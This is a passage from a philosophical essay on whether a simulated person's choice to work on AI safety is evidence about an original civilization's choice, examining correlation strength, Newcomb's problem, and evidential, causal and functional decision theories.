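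That civilization needn't be part of our simulators' past or known to them, because logical correlation requires only similar reasoning. Turchin and colleagues compare a mind to the number 12, which is found wherever there are 12 apples or 12 matches. If a mind is a computation, it is likewise located wherever that computation takes place.

The reply first assumes that base reality is very large and varied. Our evidence for a large universe comes from telescopes inside what may be a simulation, so Schwarz's doubt about trusting such evidence applies here too. If the simulators copied their own sky, our observations would correctly suggest that base reality is large, but we can't check whether they did.

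The large-universe reply also requires that a civilization like ours be possible under the laws of base reality. If the simulators invented our physics, extra planets governed by other laws won't help. Tomasik allows for freak exceptions, such as a brain that forms by chance from random particles, but such a brain has no civilization to save. A large universe can therefore supply originals for civilizations that might have existed and for reruns that branched off early, but not for a world with invented physics. Covering that case would require modal realism, the view that everything possible exists, which is a far bolder assumption than a large universe.

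An infinite universe may hold infinitely many original civilizations and infinitely many simulated ones, with no obvious ratio between them. Turchin and colleagues suggest counting only the simulations in the observable universe, but that would leave out the distant civilizations on which the reply relies. Bostrom has suggested measuring the fraction of simulated people within larger and larger spheres and seeing where it settles, but Carlsmith says this approach has significant problems. The problem affects any estimate of our chance of being an original civilization, but not whether one exists. A finite but enormous universe avoids it and may be enough for the reply to work.

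A universe that large will also contain civilizations much like ours that choose recklessly, and others that choose cautiously. Exact duplicates of us would have to choose as we do, but merely similar civilizations would not. A bigger universe makes the first premise more likely to be true, but not the second.

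## How closely a simulated choice would match the original one

Even if an original civilization faced our choice about AI, the correlation argument works only if its people chose much as we do. Few of them would be exact duplicates of us, so the match is a matter of degree, and quantifying it is useful.

### What counts as a match

Two choices are logically correlated when shared reasoning links them and neither causes the other. This excludes some kinds of agreement. If the simulators watched us and adopted our AI policy, our policy would have caused theirs. If a sedative in the water supply made both populations timid, their choices would match because of the sedative, not their reasoning. Chance agreement is also excluded. Two strangers who each toss a coin will agree half the time, but knowing one result doesn't help predict the other.

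Match strength, or *r*, measures how much likelier the original is to choose safety if you do than if you don't:

*r* = P(original chooses safety, given that I do) − P(original chooses safety, given that I don't).

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* uses a difference of the same form (EDT is evidential decision theory). The probabilities are the chooser's own, so two people can reasonably give different values to the link between them. The value ranges from −1, for a counterpart who always does the opposite of what you do, to 1, for one who is certain to do the same.

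Two people can agree often even when *r* is low. If you and a stranger each choose safety 90% of the time for unrelated reasons, you will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But *r* is 0, because the stranger's chance of choosing safety is 90% whatever you choose. The table compares this case with closer relationships, using made-up numbers.

| You and the original | Chance the original chooses safety if you do | Chance if you don't | *r* |
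|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates with identical inputs | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Similar reasoners who each slip 10% of the time | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |
| The same pair, when you are already 95% sure that the reasoning favors safety | 89.5% | 64.3% | 0.25 |
| Equally likely to be exact duplicates or strangers | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Strangers who each choose safety 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In the second row, you and the original share a line of reasoning that you initially think is as likely to favor safety as not. Each of you follows it 90% of the time. If you choose safety, there is a 90% chance that the reasoning favors it, so the original chooses safety with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

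The third row shows that *r* can be much lower for the same two people when one of them knows more. If you are nearly sure that the reasoning favors safety, then choosing against safety would probably mean you had made a mistake, and your mistakes are no evidence about the original's. Similarly, if you don't know what 17 × 24 is, the answer on your calculator is strong evidence of what mine will show. But if you already know it is 408 and your calculator shows 409, you learn that yours is broken but nothing about mine.

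A middling *r* can also reflect doubt about whether two choices are closely linked. In one of Finnveden's examples, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that another agent's choice is certain to match its own and a 50% chance that the two are unconnected, which gives an *r* of 0.5. Finding out which is true would change *r* to 1 or 0, but these are equally likely, so its expected value is still 0.5.

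### Software twins and rougher copies

Carlsmith offers a case in which *r* is exactly 1. You are a deterministic AI program that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, puts it far away, and gives both of you identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. Your twin writes whatever you write on the whiteboard, even though no signal has time to pass between you, and you couldn't make the two boards differ even for a prize of ten million dollars. The match is certain, but causal and evidential decision theorists dispute whether it gives you a reason to send the million.

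One reader proposed flipping a coin to make the twins' whiteboards differ. But a coin inside the deterministic simulation would land the same way for both twins. A truly random coin could land differently for each, but then the twins would no longer have identical inputs.

The twins don't have to choose at the same time. Carlsmith imagines a copy of the program stored since Monday where nobody could tamper with it. You choose on Friday, then run the copy on the same inputs you had, and it makes the same choice. So the match between a simulated person and an original needn't be weaker just because the original chose long ago.

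Carlsmith then considers cases where the match is less exact. The copying may introduce small errors, one twin may have a blue hat and the other a red one, or the surroundings may be slightly random. The whiteboards might soon differ, but he thinks a strong correlation between the choices about money would very plausibly survive. A light that tells you your twin has already chosen threatens the correlation more. Some people who see such a light will decide they can't affect the other's choice and might as well take the thousand. If your twin saw no light, the two of you are no longer solving quite the same problem.

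Rough copies also match better when they think carefully. Exact twins would make the same choice even if each spun around with eyes closed and then pressed the first button it saw. Rough copies who chose that way would soon make different choices, but they might still agree if real money was at stake and they thought the matter through. This seems to be the right model for AI safety. A simulated researcher who weighs the evidence about AI risk probably has a fairly high *r* with an original researcher who weighs similar evidence, while someone who picks a career on a whim has much less in common with anyone's reasoning.

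*Notes on can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith, holds that exact duplicates are both *you* until they observe different things, much as Tallinn treated Fred. On that view the perfect match isn't surprising, because only one person is choosing. But this doesn't tell us how closely choices would match between people whose observations already differ.

### How well people match their past selves

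Nobody can measure *r* between a simulated person and an original. But a couple of informal tests have measured how well people match themselves at another time, and the results are lower than one might guess.

*Self similarity experiment* quotes an experiment by Tobias Baumann, who picked random positions without an obvious best move from the previous month's online chess games and decided afresh what to play. Baumann expected to repeat the original move about 80% of the time but did so in only 10 of 25 positions. Differences in context, such as the time of day and not being in a real game, seemed the most likely explanation.

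The experimenter then tried something similar with the board game Othello, using 144 positions from games played in 2015. The move chosen in 2020 matched the original in 57% of them. Agreement was 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1 that gives less credit for matches when there were few legal moves. In 76% of the positions, the 2015 move was among those that seemed plausible in 2020.

These tests were tiny, with one person each, and they measured agreement rather than *r*. They probably understate how well people would match on a broad question such as whether to take AI risk seriously, because several moves in a board game are often about equally good and a trivial difference can change which one a player picks. The Othello player sometimes picked arbitrarily among plausible moves.

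Baumann meant the comparison as a rough upper limit on how similar two different people could be. Someone in a faithful replay could exceed that limit, since the counterpart is the same person on the same day in nearly the same situation. Someone in a rerun that left real history generations ago has no such counterpart and would probably fall well below the limit.

### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

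Two LessWrong users argued in 2015 about whether imperfect copies would match the originals closely enough. The thread was about a proposal to build simulations with pleasant afterlives, partly because doing so would be evidence that we already live in one. The defender of the proposal said that we can't tell whether we are originals or copies, and that all of them make the same decisions. The critic replied that the copies might agree with each other while the originals decided differently, since the defender had earlier described the copies as approximate, like several biographies of the same person.

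The defender answered that the copies might differ in small ways, such as their choice of words, but would agree on major life decisions "necessarily by design," including whether to support building simulations.

The critic was right that agreement among copies isn't enough to show that they match the original. If a thousand simulated people all run on the same flawed model of a brain, they may agree perfectly with each other because of the flaw. Each could have an *r* of 1 with the other copies and 0 with the original, and another thousand copies would add no evidence about the original. But the critic went too far in saying that the originals *do* choose differently, because imperfect copying implies only that they might. A copy that has lost a few memories of school could still reach the same view about AI.

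The defender was right that people can match on one broad decision without matching on every detail, but major decisions aren't always stable. *MWI, copies and probability* considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which people keep branching into copies for whom random events turn out differently. It suggests that after a day almost all the copies would be virtually identical, even going to bed at the same time. After decades they would differ even on major decisions, with different jobs, probably different partners, and homes in different places.

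A decision is stable when the reasons for it are strong compared with the accidents that could change it. Someone whom almost any reading of the evidence would have convinced about AI risk probably has a like-minded counterpart, while someone who entered the field after a chance conversation at a party may not. Small risks also add up over time. If there is a 3% chance each year that some accident permanently breaks the link between your choice and your counterpart's, an *r* that starts at 1 falls to 0.97 after one year and to about 0.40 after thirty.

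The defender's phrase "by design" fits simulators who want to bring back the dead, since they would check each simulated life against the surviving records. If they corrected every departure from those records, a simulated choice would match a recorded original one very well, but partly because the original choice had causally shaped the simulation. *r* could then be close to 1 even if the two people reasoned differently, and decision theories disagree about whether such a match should count.

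### What else can weaken the match

Simulators can interfere in a world without affecting the match, provided they leave the decision about AI alone. If they deflected an asteroid, people would go on reasoning about AI as before, but making a minister ignore a warning about AI would interfere with the decision. Suppose the correlation *r* between your choice and the original one would be 0.6 without interference, and there is a 25% chance that the simulators settle your choice at random. Then *r* falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. If they instead reversed your choice in that 25% of cases, *r* would fall to 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

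Simulated people may also have evidence that nobody in the original civilization had, such as a glitch in the sky or a message from the simulators. If a simulated person chooses safety after seeing a glitch, that may still be evidence that the original chose safety without seeing one, provided both would have chosen it for the same reasons and the glitch has no bearing on those reasons. But if the simulated person gives up safety work because of the glitch, that choice is poor evidence about the original's, since the original never saw the glitch.

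Evidence about what the original actually did weakens the correlation even more. Finnveden imagines three people in a circle who start out thinking they are fairly similar. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbor on the right, and usually learns before choosing whether that neighbor paid. Each person's choice is then still good evidence about the neighbor on the left, but hardly any evidence about the neighbor on the right, whose choice they have probably already seen.

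The same asymmetry could arise between a simulation and its original. If the simulators showed us a reliable history of their civilization's AI policy, our *r* with that civilization would drop to zero, since nothing we did could change our estimate of what it chose. People in the original civilization would have no such record of us, so their choices could still be strong evidence about ours.

The greatest threat to the match is a simulation whose purpose is to vary the decision about AI. Suppose the simulators want to know how caution affects a civilization's survival, so they make half their populations cautious by temperament and half reckless, regardless of what the original was like. A person in one of these runs who chooses safety learns something about which half they are in and nothing about the original, so *r* is 0. If 80% of simulated people like us live in such runs, and the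 other 20% have an *r* of 0.6, the overall figure is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. (This assumes that safety is an equally common choice in both groups, so that choosing it gives no hint about which group one belongs to.)

The match is closer if the simulators vary people's circumstances instead of their minds. They might change which company leads the field, or how soon the first serious accident happens. A simulated person's choice would still be some evidence of how the original humans weighed danger against gain, because both have the same kind of mind. *r* would be lower than in a replay, because the original may have faced easier or harder circumstances, but it would probably be above zero. Simulators who want to predict how real civilizations behave have a reason to prefer this design. Those who want the greatest variety for the least effort may prefer to simulate close calls, which match badly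 for the same reason that Othello moves do.

### One person's choice and a civilization's

A civilization's AI policy results from the choices of many researchers, executives, officials and voters. So even a perfect match between a simulated person and one counterpart may be very weak evidence of what the original civilization did.

Suppose 10,001 people in the original civilization settle its AI policy by majority vote, and each independently has a 50% chance of choosing caution. Any given vote would decide the result about 0.8% of the time. If your counterpart is one of the voters and does exactly what you do, your *r* with that person is 1, but your *r* with the civilization's policy is only 0.008. Even this perfect match would give you only the influence of one ordinary voter in base reality.

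The result is very different if everyone is responding to the same argument for caution. Say you initially think the argument is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each person in both worlds has a 60% chance of choosing caution if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak. Your choice is very poor evidence about any other individual's, with an *r* of just 0.04. But among 10,001 voters individual differences average out, so the majority is almost certain to choose caution if the argument is strong and reject caution if it is weak. Your probability that the argument is strong rises to 60% if you choose caution and falls to 40% if you don't. Your *r* with the original civilization's policy is therefore about 0.2, five times your *r* with any individual in it.

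This second kind of evidence soon runs out. Once you have watched a thousand people consider the argument and 600 of them have chosen caution, you can be practically certain that it is strong, and your own response adds almost nothing. People who work on AI safety have already seen how many others react to the usual arguments, so their choices probably provide little new evidence of this kind. Someone among the first to face a new question, such as how to respond to an unfamiliar warning sign in an AI system, provides more. Watching other people doesn't weaken the match with a close counterpart in the same way, because the counterpart has your quirks as well as considering the same argument.

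A person's reason for making the choice also matters. Carlsmith considers a voter on an isolated island who votes because doing so is evidence that like-minded people elsewhere will vote too. Following the AI researcher Abram Demski, he points out that the more a decision depends on unusual decision theory, the less it is correlated with the decisions of people who don't think that way. The islander may have good evidence that decision theorists are voting in large numbers, but they are a small part of the electorate. Carlsmith allows that many people may follow a rough version of the same reasoning without putting it into words. Still, a choice to take up AI safety because of the correlation argument is mainly evidence about originals who find that argument convincing, while the same choice made because advanced AI looks dangerous is evidence about a much larger group.

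*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) is the most developed formal treatment of imperfect similarity. It is about agents in distant parts of a large universe who have different goals and can't communicate, but who may do better if each takes the others' goals into account. Treutlein divides them into cooperators, who share the same or an equivalent decision procedure, and everyone else, who chooses independently of the cooperators. The model represents partial similarity as uncertainty about which group another agent belongs to. Since the independent agents do the same thing whatever a cooperator chooses, a cooperator can ignore them when comparing its options. Treutlein proves that if all agents choose independently, the only stable outcomes are the equilibria of ordinary game theory, in which each agent does what is best for itself given what the others do.

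Treutlein concedes that the sharp division isn't entirely realistic. For example, a cooperator might believe that agents outside the group are *less* likely to cooperate if the cooperator does, which would make *r* negative.

In this model, doubting that an agent is a cooperator has the same effect as giving that agent less weight, because each agent's contribution adds to the total. AI policy may not work that way. If exactly 100 of the 10,001 voters, including your counterpart, decide as you do, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, your *r* with the policy is roughly two-thirds, because 100 votes moving together often decide a close election. If instead there is a 1% chance that all 10,001 decide as you do and a 99% chance that only your counterpart does, the expected number of matching votes is still about 100, but *r* is only about 0.02. And if each of the other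 voters in the first case has a 52% chance of choosing caution, or a 48% chance, the 100 votes decide the result only about one time in 700. So besides estimating how many people reason like you, you need to know how the others are leaning and how the civilization turns individual choices into a policy.

The model takes the links between agents as given and doesn't show how to tell whether two decisions are linked. Treutlein explains why this is hard for agents who are similar but not identical. To work out what your choice implies about the other agent, you have to predict how a slightly different mind would reason in a slightly different situation, while that mind is trying to predict you. You can't settle the probabilities before you choose, because settling them involves some of your choices. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this problem with his doubts that this kind of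 cooperation has practical implications for humans. A simulated person trying to estimate *r* faces the same difficulty. The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 used here are illustrations, and no existing method could replace them with measurements.

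## Evidential decision theory and the causal objection

Even if a simulated person's choice perfectly matches the original person's, it doesn't follow that the match is a reason to act. Philosophers have debated choices of this kind since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb.

### Newcomb's problem

You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly accurate predictor has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. You know all of this, but not what it predicted.

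*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick thought two ways of reasoning about the problem both seem valid. If you take both boxes, the predictor has probably foreseen it and you will probably get only $1,000, so you should take one. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you will be $1,000 richer if you take both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between maximizing expected utility and dominance, the principle of choosing an act that turns out better whatever the facts are.

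Causal and evidential decision theorists both maximize expected value, but they use different probabilities. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, write the two rules for an act *A* with possible outcomes *Oᵢ* as

evidential value of *A* = Σ P(*Oᵢ* | *A*) × V(*Oᵢ*)

causal value of *A* = Σ P(*A* ⇒ *Oᵢ*) × V(*Oᵢ*)

where V is the value of an outcome, P(*Oᵢ* | *A*) is its probability given that you do *A*, and *A* ⇒ *Oᵢ* means "if I were to do *A*, *Oᵢ* would happen."

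If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an evidential value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an evidential value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal theorist instead treats the chance that the opaque box is full as fixed, since choosing can't change it, and concludes that taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever that chance is.

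### The original's choice as the filled box

For a simulated person, the original civilization's choice about AI takes the place of the opaque box. The original either chose safety and gained a vast future or it didn't, and nobody in the simulation can change that. The $1,000 corresponds to whatever you would give up to work on safety, such as a more comfortable career. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, nobody had to predict your choice, because the match between your choice and the original's comes from shared reasoning. You might also be the original, in which case your choice determines what the box contains.

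Suppose there is one original instance and 1,000 simulated ones, and you can't tell which you are. Your chance of being the original is *p* = 1/1,001. Safety work is worth 1,000 units if the original does it and nothing if a simulated person does. The comfortable career is worth 5 units to you alone.

The figure for *p* comes from dividing your confidence evenly among the instances. Elga argues for this in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his example, researchers copy a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the copying. When Al wakes, unsure whether he is Al or the duplicate, he should give heads a 10% chance, and should still do so if he learns that he is Al. So "heads, and I am Al" is a ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al."

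In a variant of the experiment, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should again give heads 10%. So "heads, and I am Al" is also a ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate." The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since the coin doesn't affect who he is, Al should be as confident of being the duplicate as of being himself.

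Elga's principle covers only people whose experiences are indistinguishable. It doesn't cover simulated people who have different books on their shelves, so an even split of credence in their case needs something like Carlsmith's reasoning about the numbered white rooms.

With *p* in hand, the two theories give very different results. A causal theorist credits safety work with *p*, or about 0.001, of its value in base reality. That comes to about 1 unit, so the career wins. An evidential theorist adds the case in which you are simulated, where choosing safety makes the original likelier to have chosen it by *r*. The credit is then

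*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

If *r* is 0.5, the evidential credit is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.5. Safety work is then worth about 500 units, far more than the career. With a million simulated instances, the evidential credit would still be about 0.5, but the causal credit would fall to about one millionth.

The two theories disagree in this example because the career benefits only you. An evidential theorist needn't prefer safety work to helping people now, since matching instances multiply the value of short-term help too, as Tomasik's essay showed.

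### The causal theorist's case

A causal theorist can accept that the choices are correlated. Suppose you know that you are simulated, and you think there is a 60% chance that the original chose safety. Finding yourself choosing safety might reasonably raise your estimate. But your choice didn't affect the original's, which would have been the same if you had spent your life treating malaria. A historian in base reality who knew what the original chose would advise you to treat malaria either way, because your work on AI can't benefit the original's future. The philosopher David Lewis called acting for the sake of good news "managing the news," and a causal theorist doesn't consider it a way to do good.

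Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) shows how bad this can look. Professor Evidentia, who runs an "evidential altruism lab," prepares to give a visitor an electric shock for the visitor's own good. The week before, a device scanned both their brains and predicted whether the professor would give the shock today. If it predicted a shock, it left the visitor alone. If it predicted no shock, it gave her 20 shocks that week. The device is nearly always right, so if the professor shocks the visitor today, the visitor probably suffers only one shock in total. Otherwise, she has probably already suffered 20.

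The visitor remembers what happened last week. She has all of Evidentia's evidence and more, shares the goal of minimizing her own shocks, and doesn't want Evidentia to fire. When she tries to explain what she remembers, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would make the shock pointless.

A simulated person who leaves a sick neighbor without help in order to get good news about another civilization seems uncomfortably like Evidentia. The neighbor really suffers, and the neglect does not benefit the other civilization.

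But Elga's causal theorist, Professor Causey, looks no better. He keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that scan the brains of people approaching them. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, that person gets a shock either way, and a slightly worse one if they don't touch it. If it predicts that they won't, they get no shock either way, and would hear a pleasant melody if they touched it. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and always gets a shock, while others who leave the outlets alone get none.

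Causey can reply that an outcome without a shock was never available to him. Causal theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem, where people who take both boxes nearly always find one empty but still get the most available to them. Elga thinks the two professors face essentially the same kind of choice, and he suspects that the details of the stories mislead our intuitions about at least one of them. He doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. A defender of either theory therefore has to explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting, and Evidentia's behavior alone doesn't refute evidential decision theory.

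### Evidentialist replies

The best-known reply to causal theorists is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up rich. You could practice with play money until you were convinced that the box is full whenever you take it alone. This reply is much weaker for simulated people, because they have no record of past simulations and their originals, and they never learn the outcome in their own case.

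Carlsmith's software twins are more useful here, since the match between them is certain without any record. If you are 99% sure before choosing that your twin will keep the thousand dollars, a causal calculation values sending the million at only $10,000, 1% of what your twin might send you. Yet you know that if you send it, your twin will too, and you will get the full million. It is odd to base a decision on a figure you know would be wrong if you acted on it. This seems a good reason to count the choice of an exact duplicate. Giving partial credit for a partial match is a further step, but giving full credit when *r* is 1 and none when it is 0.99 would be strange.

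The twins run on deterministic programs, and we might too if we are simulated. Elga poses a dilemma for causal theorists about deterministic worlds. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends causal theorists by treating the laws of nature as predictors. The defense also relies on the fact that a causal theorist's estimate of what an act would achieve can change as the theorist becomes more confident of choosing it. So determinism alone hasn't ended the dispute.

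MacAskill and colleagues offer an argument for people who find causal decision theory more plausible but aren't certain of it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if the predictor predicted that you would take B alone, and none otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential theorist expects to save 9.9 lives by taking B alone and 1.1 by taking both, a difference of 8.8. A causal theorist expects taking both to save one more life than taking B alone.

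The universe probably contains many other people who face similar problems and reason somewhat as you do. Your choice is evidence about theirs, so their existence raises the stakes for evidential decision theory but not for causal decision theory. If you give evidential decision theory a 1% chance of being right, and weigh each theory by its probability and by what is at stake, you should take B alone once the evidential stakes have grown by a factor of 11.25. If your choice raises the chance that each of the others takes B alone by one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough to reach that factor. MacAskill and colleagues add that the same reasoning works for someone undecided between causal and functional decision theory.

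"The Evidentialist's Wager" uses examples to support hedging between decision theories, which its argument depends on. Suppose the opaque box may hold a million doses and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. It seems right to leave the gum, even if you think causal decision theory is probably correct. In an experiment by the same researchers and some coauthors, people were more likely to take only the opaque box when the stakes were higher for the evidential theory. Another example is a $5 book from the year 10,000 that settles the dispute. With lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it. Yet according to either theory, buying the book is worse than making the right choice immediately.

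In the example with 1,000 simulated instances, safety work is worth about 1 unit to a causal theorist and 500 to an evidential one, compared with 5 for the career. Someone who hedges should choose safety work if they give evidential decision theory more than about a 0.8% chance of being right.

There are serious objections to hedging between decision theories, and MacAskill and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether one should. If you are unsure which decision theory is right, you should presumably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and then how to handle uncertainty about that, with no obvious place to stop. A person could instead follow whichever theory they find most probable, and the wager gives that person no reason to act differently.

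Another problem is that some people who reason like you may want the opposite of what you want. In one example, you can give a good charity $10,000 for certain and possibly $20,000 more. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, but donates to an organization that undoes the charity's work. Since your twin will choose as you do, the evidential stakes drop from $9,600 to $4,800, compared with $10,000 for a causal theorist.

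MacAskill and colleagues answer that among a vast number of correlated people, it would be a striking coincidence if good and evil twins canceled out. But if you have no idea which kind is more common, your choice brings no good news on balance, however lopsided the true numbers are. You need some reason to expect more good twins. Your own case provides a modest one, because you are the only known example of someone who reasons as you do, and that example has your values. The evil-twin objection is less troubling for the correlation argument than for the wager in general, because an original humanity would probably have wanted to survive as much as we do.

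The wager also proves too much in an infinite universe. On one leading method for comparing infinite worlds, we should follow evidential decision theory if we give it any probability above zero. Almost no argument against the theory could then change what we should do, and the wager begins to look like Pascal's mugging. That method also conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if some people in it are better off and nobody is worse off. The wager is most persuasive to someone who gives the theory a substantial probability, say 20%, and so isn't relying on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

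### When you already know your motives

An evidential theorist can avoid Evidentia's conclusion. She can presumably sense in herself whatever the device detected, such as a readiness to fire. Once she has taken that into account, firing gives her no further evidence about last week, so she has no reason to fire.

Philosophers call this the tickle defense. The standard example is a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Noticing the desire gives you evidence that you have the lesion. Once you have that evidence, whether you smoke is no further evidence about the lesion, so the desire is said to "screen off" the smoking.

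The same defense can also remove the evidential reason for safety work. If you and a similar reasoner each act against your shared reasoning 10% of the time, *r* drops from 0.64 to about 0.07 once you have examined your motives and are 99% sure that this reasoning favors safety. If you are certain, *r* is 0, and the evidential theorist's credit for safety work falls to *p*, the same as the causal theorist's.

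People rarely know their own motives that well. Many find out how much they care about something only when they have to give something up for it, so they can learn about their motives from the choice itself. The problem also doesn't arise for exact duplicates, because they share their slips as well as their reasons. Knowing your motives would make your choice uninformative about a duplicate only if you could already predict that choice, and then you would have little left to decide.

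The problem is worse for looser matches, where two people share a temperament or an argument but take the final step separately. The correlation argument relies mostly on these matches. An evidential theorist who uses the tickle defense to avoid shocking visitors can't ignore that defense when deciding whether to work on AI safety.

### When the original's fate is settled

Evidential theorists also see no point in acting to get news they already have. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, they would take both. Elga notes that Evidentia would have no reason to fire if she already knew what had happened last week, whatever it was.

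In the most familiar kind of ancestor simulation, the simulators descend from the original humanity, so the original humanity survived. For a simulated person who knows this, choosing safety provides no further evidence of that survival. The choice might still be evidence about how well things went, since a civilization can survive the arrival of AI and make poor use of its future. But people who work to prevent extinction mostly care about survival, and *r* for survival is 0.

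Alien simulators could exist whether or not the original humanity survived, so we still wouldn't know its fate, and our choice could be evidence about it. Whether the same is true of a misaligned AI depends on where the AI came from. If the original humanity built it and lost control of it, that humanity failed, and our choice gives us no further evidence about its fate. If the AI came from another planet and is studying civilizations like ours, our choice could be evidence, as it could with alien simulators.

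| If we are simulated, who runs the simulation? | Fate of the original humanity | *r* for survival | Credit for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its descendants | It survived | 0 | about 0.001 |
| An AI that destroyed it | It died out | 0 | about 0.001 |
| Aliens, or an AI from elsewhere | Unknown | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The table uses the earlier values of *p* and *r*, and each row assumes that we know who the simulators would be. Because we don't, our choice still gives some evidence about what the original humanity chose. Suppose you think your replay is equally likely to be run by the descendants of a cautious humanity or by an AI that destroyed a reckless one, and that people in a replay choose as the original did 80% of the time. The chance that your simulators are descendants then rises to 80% if you choose safety and falls to 20% if you don't. So *r* is 0.6, although it would be 0 if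 you knew which simulators you had.

The original's fate is already fixed in both replays, like the contents of Newcomb's box. The evidential reason to choose safety disappears only if you learn what that fate was. Being fairly sure of it weakens the reason. For example, if you started out 95% confident that your simulators were descendants, *r* would be about 0.16.

Evidential decision theory therefore gives a simulated researcher a reason to do safety work only until they learn whether the original humanity survived. A researcher who dropped the work on hearing either outcome would be following the theory correctly. Updateless decision theorists avoid this by keeping to the policy that looked best before the news arrived.

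### Safety as evidence of being simulated

The formula *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* assumes that choosing safety gives you no evidence about whether you are simulated. But it can, because only civilizations that survive can run ancestor simulations. Suppose that all civilizations like ours choose alike, and that if they choose safety, they survive and run 1,000 faithful replays each. If you choose safety, you are almost certainly simulated. If you choose a life of pleasure instead, nobody survives to simulate you, so you must be an original whose choice has deprived humanity of its future.

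This can look like a paradox, because safety work saves the future only if an original human does it, yet choosing to do it suggests that you are simulated. It has led to speculation that our universe is a sort of Newcomb's problem that somebody is running to see whether we will work for a future we probably don't have.

For an evidential theorist who cares about everyone, the paradox disappears. If you choose safety, you should expect that the original civilization survived and that you are probably one of the people it simulated, whereas if you choose pleasure, you should expect that it died out. The world in which it survived is far better, whichever instance you are. Probably being simulated is no reason to divide the value of the future by 1,001, because in this example the original makes the same choice you do. Only someone who cared mainly about their own survival would have a reason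 to avoid evidence that they are simulated, because a simulated life may end early.

A causal theorist may well agree with an evidential theorist about what to do. Under these assumptions nobody can be simulated and also choose pleasure, so a causal theorist who leans toward pleasure must become more confident of being an original, whose choice decides everything. If the future is worth 1,000 units and a life of pleasure 5, this theorist will go back and forth, because leaning toward pleasure makes safety work look worth nearly 1,000 units and leaning toward safety makes it look worth about 1. But if the future is worth more than 5 × 1,001 = 5,005 units, safety work is the better choice even at a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original, and the two theories agree. So the case resembles Newcomb's problem only for some combinations of the number of simulations and how much depends on our choice.

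Choosing safety also may not be evidence of being simulated, depending on which civilizations are simulated. Suppose there are 100 original civilizations, 50 cautious and 50 reckless, and only the cautious ones survive and run 1,000 simulations each. If they simulate only their own histories, there are 50,000 simulated cautious civilizations and no simulated reckless ones. A cautious civilization then has about a 0.1% chance of being an original, while a reckless one is certain to be. If they instead simulate cautious and reckless civilizations equally often, both kinds have about a 0.2% chance of being an original, so the choice is not evidence of being simulated.

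Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that if we think our civilization has a substantial chance of running many ancestor simulations, we should believe we are in one. Thomas denies that finding simulations in our world, or running them ourselves, must make it more likely that we are simulated. New evidence raises the odds of being simulated only if a simulated person is more likely to have it than an original person is.

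Thomas gives an example in which the people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, each of those creates 100 more, and the process stops there. About 99% of all the worlds then contain no simulations, so finding simulations in ours would be evidence that we are originals. If every world counts equally, the odds that we are simulated would fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1. He notes that for people who accept evidential decision theory, this question could affect whether we should run simulations.

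The 2015 LessWrong proposal to build simulations with pleasant afterlives treats evidence of being simulated as something to seek. Working toward such simulations was meant to make people more confident of an afterlife with those they have lost. The plan also included preventing extinction, from AI or any other cause, because an extinct civilization could not build the simulations.

The author compared the idea to the Calvinist doctrine of irresistible grace, in which people also act to conform with an outcome that seems already determined. The author expected the idea to appeal to people who would take one box, but thought that people who would take both boxes should also become more confident of an afterlife when they see others working on the project, because the same thing has probably happened one level up. If Thomas is right, this evidence may be weak or absent. A causal theorist could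 still support building the simulations for the sake of the people who would live in them, but would deny that this could help people who have already died.

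## Functional and updateless decision theory: choosing for every instance at once

An evidential theorist works on AI safety because doing so is good news about the original civilization. People who already know their own motives, or what happened to the original, learn no such news from their choice. Functional and updateless decision theory offer a reason that doesn't depend on news. Under both, a person considers what all of their instances should do.

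### The output of a shared procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in a person's beliefs and aims and returns an act. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 though neither affects the other. Imagining a different answer to the sum means imagining a different number on both displays. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for this relation, in which both displays depend on the same sum.

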